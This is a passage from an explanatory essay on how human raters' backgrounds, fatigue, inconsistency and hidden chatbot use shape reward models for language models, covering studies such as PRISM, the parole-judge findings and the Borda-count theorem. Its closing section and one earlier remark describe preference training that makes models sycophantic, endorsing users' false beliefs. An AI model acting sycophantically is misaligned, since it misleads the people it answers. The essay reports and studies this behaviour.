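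The interviews were assigned by chance, so differences between the candidates are unlikely to explain these patterns. But the graders were filling in a 15-minute survey and hired nobody. The study also tested many traits at once, so the effects found in only one country are less certain. Real decisions show signs of similar differences. Some recruiters in Li and colleagues' hiring study were stricter than others, and Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's underwriters treated applicants with similar finances differently.

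### A strict officer and a lenient one

Suppose two loan officers see identical applicants, and the strict officer approves 60% while the lenient one approves 90%. If each handles half the files, a model trained on their decisions learns a score of 0.75, which matches neither officer's approval rate. With the model, an applicant's result no longer depends on which officer they get.

The result is worse if the strict officer works at the southern branch and the lenient one at the northern branch. The model then learns 0.6 for southerners and 0.9 for northerners. It treats applicants differently because of where they live, though neither officer did, and a cutoff of 0.7 would exclude the whole south. The bank could include the officer's identity as a feature during training, then score every new applicant as if the same officer were deciding. This works only if some officers handled applicants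 from both branches. Otherwise the bank can't tell from the files whether the gap came from the officers or the applicants.

Before training its scoring model, Aspiring Minds had at least three people with experience in human resources or training in psychology rate each video, and averaged their scores. It also dropped raters who agreed too little with the others. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove a careful rater with an unusual view. Teodorescu and colleagues propose measuring graders' traits and correcting the scores before training. This can put strict and lenient graders on the same scale, but it can't show how strict they should have been.

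### Who the raters are

OpenAI also used agreement to choose the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive texts and rank answers, then compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and were asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. That question partly replaced demographic quotas, which OpenAI could not legally use in hiring. The roughly 40 contractors came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The screening doesn't seem to have produced unusually high agreement. Members of the screened group agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate group that had not been screened.

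Only 19 people answered an anonymous survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, about nine in ten had a university degree, and there were similar numbers of men and women. The labelers for OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no published information about how OpenAI chose its raters for GPT-4 and its follow-up work.

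OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the InstructGPT labels. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases. Most of the prompts came from customers, whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to a specific group of people, and don't claim that it was the right group.

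Researchers have since built public datasets with much broader groups of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, an online research panel, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They aimed for samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries to keep a few large workforces from dominating.

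Each PRISM participant filled in a detailed profile and then held up to six conversations with language models, some about personal values or controversial subjects. In the opening turn of each conversation, they saw up to four answers from different models and rated each with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted to record how people differ. Every rating is linked to the participant's profile. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

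*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from researchers at Meta that covers more languages than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Raters chose the answer they preferred from a set of four, and explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education.

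| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Origin | Many from the Philippines, Bangladesh and the US, in a survey of 19 | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Recruitment | Freelancing site and labelling company, with a screening test | Online research panel, with country quotas | Labelling platform, with training and attention tests |
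| Share in English | Over 96% | 99% | 34% |
| Balanced on age, sex and ethnicity | No | Subsets in the US and UK | Subsets in all five countries |
| Raters per prompt | Usually one per comparison | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

### How much a rater's background explains

People differ widely in what they want from a chatbot, even within one country. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, in the same five countries. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country the average choice was near the balanced answers, but substantial numbers of people leaned in each direction. Knowing a rater's country would therefore help little in predicting which answer they would choose.

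Participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, rating each between 86 and 89 on average on a scale of 0 to 100. They disagreed about whether it mattered that an AI reflected their own values, with answers spread across the scale and an average of 54.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, and compared the ratings by sex, politics, ethnicity and age. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. After adjusting for the other traits, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated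 them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the average rating.

Only seven of the 20 combinations of four background traits and five qualities showed a significant effect. Age was the only trait that affected helpfulness ratings, with people in their fifties less satisfied than those under 31.

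Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both men and women. Sorting raters by sex, party or ethnicity therefore leaves much of their disagreement unexplained. Some of it comes from differences in individual opinion, and some from raters who would answer differently on another day.

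*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of ratings and found that the importance of raters' demographics depends on the task. Age was strongly related to ratings of toxic comments and of doctors' conversations with patients, and race was strongly related to ratings of politeness. Demographics had little influence on ratings of whether a chatbot conversation was safe, even though each conversation had 123 raters and agreement was the lowest of the five sets. A developer therefore can't assume that disagreement among raters reflects their demographics. Xu and colleagues also report an earlier finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that including raters' demographics did not improve a language model's predictions of individual ratings.

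In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many overlapping subsets of PRISM and Community Alignment to see which choices a model could predict without training on them. In PRISM, facts about the rater only modestly helped explain where the models succeeded. They mattered much more in Community Alignment, mainly because the models did worse on unseen choices by people with no more than secondary education.

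### Training on one group's feedback

Differences between raters matter for a chatbot only if training passes them on to the model. Ali and colleagues tested whether it does by training separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They repeated the experiment on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results.

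| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences, of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, were statistically significant but small. They appeared only in the quality the raters judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

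The results don't show that one group's feedback trains better models. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the outputs, so "more emotionally aware" means only that GPT-4o-mini rated them higher on emotional awareness. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' own backgrounds may have affected their judgments too. Black and conservative raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so training on their feedback may have changed the models less.

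How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 0.242 from the untrained model's level when they kept every rating, including conflicting ones. It fell by 0.158 when they used the majority verdict, and by 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since raters disagreed in about 85% of cases and the rule requiring full agreement discarded all of those.

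### What a reward model learns from a split

If raters choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Like the loan officers' 0.75, this gap could come from two different populations. In one, seven people in ten always choose A and three always choose B, perhaps because A offers religious comfort to someone who is grieving and B is secular. In the other, everyone finds the answers almost equally good and picks A seven times out of ten. A developer might want a chatbot to ask about the user's beliefs in the first case but not in the second, yet the reward gap is the same in both.

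To tell the two populations apart, the developer needs several answers from each person. Ten people who each answer once will split about seven to three in either population, and asking more people about the same pair won't help. If those who chose the religious answer about grief also choose religious answers about marriage, the split reflects a lasting difference between people. Developers can check this with PRISM and Community Alignment, which link each choice to a rater, but not with Anthropic's early public dataset, which has 115 raters but doesn't show who made each choice.

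If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, training can then make the minority's answer very rare, whether the 30% prefer B mildly or strongly.

Current models tend to give one answer where people are divided. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios in which someone must choose between two actions, such as studying with a friend or sleeping before an exam. Ten people judged each scenario, and each of 25 models gave advice on it 20 times. Even when the people were almost evenly divided, a model's answers favoured the same action more than 90% of the time on average. Answers from ten of the models agreed at least 83% of the time, so switching models would rarely have changed the advice.

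Pooling alone can't explain that result. If a reward model learned an even split exactly, it would give both answers the same score, and training would leave the starting model's odds of giving each answer unchanged. The starting model may already have been more likely to give one answer, the raters used in training may have had different views from the ten judges, or training may have amplified a small error in the scores. The researchers had also told the models to commit to a single recommendation.

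### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, a reward model ranks answers as a Borda election would. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, and the candidate with the most points wins. The paper calls the unrecorded differences "hidden context", which can include a rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week.

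For an answer a, the Borda count is the average probability that a rater, chosen at random, prefers it to another answer:

BC(a) = average over the other answers b of P(a preferred to b)

According to the theorem, the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b), given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. This is because, when the training loss is lowest, each answer's predicted average win rate matches its real one, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their real win rates.

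With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, the result can depend on which other answers the developer included. Suppose 70% of raters rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, while 30% rank them B, C, D, A. B then has the highest Borda count, though A would have won if the developer had included only A and B.

| Answer | Borda count with A, B and C | Borda count with D added |
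|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| D | Not included | 0.10 |

Without D, the reward model gives A the highest score. Adding D puts B ahead, although the same 70% of raters still prefer A to B. B gains because every rater prefers it to D, while 30% rank A below D.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 70% who favour A pretended that B was the worst answer, B's count would fall to 0.30 and A would come first again.

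They also show how pooling can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point of benefit only if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% gain 10 points only if it mentions the grant. The average benefit is 2 points if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0.8 if it doesn't. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score that higher.

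The Borda order matches the average benefit under some conditions, such as when hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. In general, though, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't record how much the rater cares. Asking raters how strong their preferences are, as PRISM does with a slider, would supply some of this information, but one person may give an 80 where another with an equally strong preference gives a 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme wishes dominate.

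### Ways to represent more people

The most direct remedy is to recruit a wider range of raters, which helps when the current raters differ from the people who will use the model. But even a representative sample leaves the 30% outvoted if the developer pools all the labels.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to an everyday request in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. They then tested whether models could learn such values from the PRISM conversations, with an AI judge standing in for a rater who consistently held them. Training on the original answers barely changed the models. When they instead asked one model to write four answers with diverse values, models fine-tuned on those answers beat their starting versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. Most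 of the answers in Community Alignment come from this method.

Adding underrepresented people late may not be enough either. Verhoeven and colleagues found the choices of less-educated raters hard to predict. Almost all of these raters had joined Community Alignment in a second round of recruitment, which was meant to correct an imbalance. Their English and topics were no different from other raters'. The reward models learned these raters' examples but did not generalise well to new ones. It's hard to tell whether education or something about the second round was responsible.

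A reward model can also record disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Such caution suits prompts like these, but on politics or religion it would favour bland answers, because almost any answer worth giving will displease somebody.

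A developer can also model each rater separately. Xu and colleagues built a network that sends a text to different specialised parts depending on who is rating it. On toxic comments, it predicted individual ratings better than all rival methods in every demographic group. On chatbot safety, where demographics mattered little, an ordinary fine-tuned language model did better than the network.

Predicting a person's ratings is easier than giving that person a better chatbot. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. Another also had a small set of adjustable numbers for each person, learned from that person's ratings. The other two were a standard model and one that received a written description of the user. Participants preferred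 both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personalized one was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings alone.

There are several possible reasons for the small gain. The median participant had contributed only 19 comparisons, and tastes may have changed in two years. People also tend to ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn some of their preferences from the questions alone. Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic. People who are missing from the data because they have never rated anything get the generic model instead of a personal one.

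Separate rewards for groups need less data from each person. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that could adopt the preferences of particular groups, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls steerable models. It also describes models that present the range of reasonable answers, and models whose answers match the distribution of views in a population. A drawback of matching a population is that two people seeking personal advice about the same problem could get opposite recommendations by chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned about the models' uniform advice, but they do not recommend this approach.

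Group rewards make sense only if a group has a shared view to learn, and the low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests that it often doesn't. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier method that gives each community its own language model and weights the models by population. Correct weights don't help if the "Democrat" model represents Democrats poorly, and it is hard to test whether it does. Someone must also decide which groups to include and where to put a person who belongs to several. Ouyang and colleagues add that a model built for one group may still affect people outside it, who had no say in its training.

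## Fatigue, haste and unstable answers

A person may judge the same case differently on different occasions. The best-known explanation is decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions in a row tires people and leads them to choose whichever option takes the least effort. If that option is usually the same, such as refusing a request, fatigue biases the labels in one direction. Fatigue does less harm if it only adds random errors.

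### Parole rulings and the judge's last break

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, most of them on requests for parole. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two food breaks, which split the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

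Refusing a prisoner's request leaves their situation unchanged, and it also seems to take less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts for favourable rulings were almost twice as long. Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges defaulted to refusal, though the study did not measure tiredness directly. The study also counted postponed decisions as refusals, and postponements made up nearly half of that category, so a model trained on these labels could not distinguish the two.

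Critics have offered other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out in the same year that prisoners were more likely to have a lawyer present shortly after a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the study overestimates the effect because judges may plan their sessions. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch. A likely refusal will fit, but a likely approval will probably overrun, so the judge hears it after lunch. The last case before each break would then usually be a refusal, however rested the judge was. This explanation requires judges to guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues report that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. An article in Nautilus dismisses the finding, arguing that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect.

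Writers on AI and law often cite the hungry judges study when they defend algorithms against charges of bias. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, argues that the evidence is too doubtful to support this defense. An algorithm trained on the judges' rulings would also learn from any refusals that fatigue had caused.

Newer data from the same setting show a weaker pattern. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examined 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, excluding postponed cases. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% later on. Differences in legal representation did not explain the fall, and there was little sign that judges aimed for a fixed session length. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, so this is not an independent replication.

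Meier and colleagues also used the order of cases as a natural experiment, since a prisoner's place in the queue should have little to do with the risk of reoffending. They estimate that each percentage point added to the chance of parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If so, the extra refusals late in a session were harmful mistakes. They could make this estimate only because the judges were inconsistent, much as inconsistent recruiters produce evidence about unconventional candidates.

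### Loan officers and nurses

Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, looked for the same pattern in a bank. They studied 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers made in March 2016 on requests from companies to change the terms of their loans. The officers handled 46 requests a day on average and refused 60% of them. Before 11:00, a typical request had an estimated 36.3% chance of approval. Later in the day the chance changed as follows:

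| Time of decision | Change in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 11:00–11:59 | −3.1 |
| 12:00–12:59 | −4.0 |
| 13:00–13:59 | −4.2 |
| 14:00–14:59 | −2.3 |
| 15:00–15:59 | +0.2 |
| 16:00–16:59 | −0.8 |
| 17:00 or later | −3.8 |

Software chose the order of the requests, so officers could not put off the difficult ones. Baer and Schnall estimate that the bank would have approved 569 more requests if officers had kept to their early-morning standard all day, and would have collected about $509,000 more from that month's decisions. The second figure assumes that, before the decision, approved and refused companies with similar files were equally likely to repay. If officers approved the companies that seemed more reliable for reasons outside the file, the bank would have collected some of that money anyway. The bank kept no record of breaks, so it is unclear whether lunch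 caused the afternoon recovery.

Approval depended much more on the officer than on the time of day. At the worst hour, the odds of approval were about 17% lower than in the early morning. One officer's odds of approving a similar request were more than nine times those of a colleague of the same rank.

The dip adds a small bias to the labels. Applying the early-morning standard all day would have raised the overall approval rate from 40% to 42%. Because the software assigned requests without regard to the hour, a model trained on these decisions would become slightly stricter with everyone. The bias would be worse if one group's requests usually arrived after 17:00, just as it was worse when the strict loan officer worked at the southern branch.

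Many other studies report decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 386,924 forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day, and a study of 87,752 emergency patients, who were less likely to get a CT scan later in the shift. But researchers have interpreted increases as signs of fatigue too, such as a rise in prescriptions late in the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that almost any trend can be explained as fatigue afterwards, and that few researchers make a prediction beforehand.

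Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. Two shifts overlapped between 13:00 and 17:00. Morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order, so a difference in their ratings would have pointed to fatigue.

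The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own usual rating for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent as a precaution. They tested both predictions in the overlapping shifts, and again by comparing calls just before and just after a break. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted one. A pilot study of 203,100 earlier judgments had also pointed to no effect.

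Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00 and 19.3% at around 18:00, so time of day alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Andersson and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in who calls and when, for example because ordinary clinics have closed. Any study that uses time of day to measure fatigue has to rule out such changes. Baer and Schnall, who measured fatigue this way, checked that the companies' later repayment showed no matching pattern by hour.

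The bank and nurse results conflict less than they seem to. At the bank's worst hour, the odds of refusal were about 1.2 times the early-morning odds. In the overlapping shifts, a tired nurse's odds of giving her usual rating were 1.07 times a rested nurse's, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 1.20. The bank's effect is at the edge of that range, and the parole study's is well outside it. The nurses also used software that guided their questions, which may have prevented lapses that a loan officer or judge would make.

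### How preference raters read

Much less is known about the people who compare chatbot answers. Most work through many pairs in a session, often for a fixed fee, and usually nobody checks their labels against an outcome. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. Direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

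In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how raters read. They had 300 participants judge 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. The researchers blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over it to read, and recorded which words each person looked at and for how long.

Participants often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. In 54% of trials they reread something, most often the answer they then chose. This rereading looks more like confirming a decision than checking whether the other answer was worse.

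Skipping text did not make raters less likely to agree. Pairs who agreed had looked at 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had looked at 57%. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly and moved between the answers more often, so slow reading may be a sign of a hard choice rather than care. Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, and raters matched the original dataset's label 59% of the time.

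Agreement among raters can hide errors caused by not reading the whole answer. If an answer begins well and ends with a false claim, three raters who stop halfway will all prefer it, and the developer will see a unanimous label. The reward model is trained on the whole answer, so it learns not to penalize the false ending.

de Langis and colleagues found no tendency to favour the answer in the first or second position. Their study cannot show whether raters tire, because each person judged only ten pairs, and the blurred text made reading slower than usual. A test of fatigue would need long sessions, pairs in random order and an identifier for each rater, so that researchers could compare a person's early and late choices.

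### Which errors average out

Suppose rested raters choose the more careful of two answers 60% of the time and tired raters choose it 30%. If half the labels come from tired raters, the careful answer is chosen in only 45% of all labels. A reward model trained on those labels then scores the less careful answer higher, even though rested raters choose the careful one more often.

Collecting more labels makes this worse, because the developer becomes more certain of the wrong ranking. The careful answer has about a 13% chance of winning a majority by luck with 100 labels, but less than a 0.1% chance with 1,000.

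If the tired raters had chosen at random instead, they would have picked the careful answer 50% of the time, and the pooled rate would have been 55%. The careful answer would still have come first, and more labels would have made that ranking more reliable. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the random choices would have reduced the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.20, so the reward model would have learned the right order with too small a difference.

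Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the general case in a short formula:

pooled rate = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the rate at which raters choose an answer in their normal state, f is the share of labels made in an altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the rate. In the example, p₀ is 0.6 and δ is −0.3, so the ranking reverses once tired raters supply more than a third of the labels. The formula does not include the number of labels.

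A shift in raters' preferences too small to notice can still matter after training. If a state such as fatigue or haste moves raters from an even split between two answers to 53% for one of them, the reward gap is 0.12. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.1), training then raises the odds of the favoured answer by a factor of about 3.3.

Shared working conditions can also make the pooled rate much less precise than it would be with the same number of independent raters. Suppose 1,000 raters work for five employers, 200 at each, and the judgments of raters at the same employer have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula for clustered samples, their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation does not bias the pooled rate, but a bad week at one employer can affect many labels at once.

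These calculations use invented values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have not measured an effect. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional approval. If so, a rater's preference for such answers should grow with exposure to distressing material, and the trained models should show the pattern mainly when users write about crisis, loneliness or loss. Testing the first prediction requires records that only the developers and their contractors hold. Outsiders can test the second, but the pattern could also appear because a company made its model warmer on purpose.

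Some corrections assume that careless people choose at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who see two answers to their own question and click on one. They generate the answers with two models, one stronger than the other, and describe each user's choices like this:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η(p − ½)

An attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model's answer with probability p, while a user who clicks at random (η = 0) picks it half the time. If p is 0.7, a user who picks it 60% of the time has η = 0.5. After enough clicks, the developer can estimate each user's η and drop the labels from users with low values.

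In the formula, carelessness can move a user's rate towards 50% but never past it, so the formula cannot represent the tired raters who chose the careful answer 30% of the time. Using it also requires knowing p. A rate of 60% could come from a fully attentive user for whom p is 0.6, or from a very careless one for whom p is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in most of their analysis that p has the same known average for everyone, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

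### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to repeat a comparison directly tests whether their labels record stable judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%).

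Agreement was 73.9% in the 46 comparisons where the participant had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% in the 29 where they had called it only slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers still used only the stronger preferences to test their reward model. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close calls that may interest a developer most.

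A person whose repeated choices match only 68% of the time can still have a clear preference. If they pick their favourite of two answers 80% of the time on each occasion, both choices will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect reward model could then predict a single choice only 80% of the time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that some labels express no preference. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Other studies have found that people form preferences on the spot, and that the wording of a question can change the preferences they form.

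To look for this in ratings of chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. The datasets were PRISM, in which participants scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. A language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

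By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs whose prompts had the same meaning, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One participant gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

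In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of response | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | 25 (57%) | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
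| Measurement artifact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, here one not yet settled | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

They recommend that developers discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, be cautious with constructed preferences, fix the task where it causes errors, and train on genuine preferences. Repeating questions cannot catch every problem, though. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently but rate something the developer did not ask about.

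Every case in the table was chosen for being inconsistent, so the percentages do not describe preference data in general. The sorting also relied on the researchers' reading of the content. Some of the gaps may reflect which answers were shown together. PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably get a low score next to a livelier one and a high score next to a dull one.

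Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on harm. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing these raters, but the analysis reports them as the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.

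The result suggests that inconsistent ratings are not just random error around the same average. But it doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and raters with high averages have less room to vary because the scale has a maximum. A filter for consistency could therefore select severe raters as well as careful ones. Background and personality explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance. The inconsistency also persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

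The experiments fall well short of showing that unstable scores lead to bad reward models. Both samples of matched items are small, and the data are scores, while most reward models learn from choices between two answers. A rater who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day would still make the same choices. People can also choose one option and give the other a higher score, so the two kinds of label may be unstable in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They also did not measure tiredness, so their results can't show how much of the instability comes from fatigue.

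### Raters who hand the task to a language model

A rater in a hurry can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit whichever one it picks. The label then reflects the chatbot's errors instead of the rater's own, and other raters may be using the same model. If people choose the careful answer 60% of the time and the chatbot always picks the other one, the ranking reverses once the chatbot supplies more than a sixth of the labels.

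*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests how different those labels might be. A language model was given the same questions, answers and personal information as the participants and predicted which answer each person would prefer. It was right in 59.6% of the cases where the person had a clear preference. Automatic judges also chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the participants did. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so a human stranger might have done poorly too. But copies of one model would probably share more of their mistakes than a group of strangers would.

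This evidence is indirect because the model was used openly as a judge, not secretly by raters. A developer who knowingly uses a model as a judge can test it for such tendencies and correct them, but one who pays for human judgments has no reason to run those tests if raters use a model secretly.

The usual quality checks may even reward raters for relying on a chatbot. Raters who use the same one will agree with one another and give similar answers when asked again, so they could do well in a screening test based on agreement. Records of reading would be harder to fake. In the mouse-tracking study, a participant who chose an answer without reading it would have left almost no record of mouse movement over the text. The researchers discarded the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than a tenth of the words, and suspected that some had clicked ahead by accident.

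## How preference labels come to reward agreement

Even a rested rater who reads every word may choose an answer because it agrees with the user. Training on many such choices can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when that is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A sycophantic answer tells the user they are basically right and describes how the body supposedly converts the tissue, while a corrective answer says that muscle cannot turn into fat.

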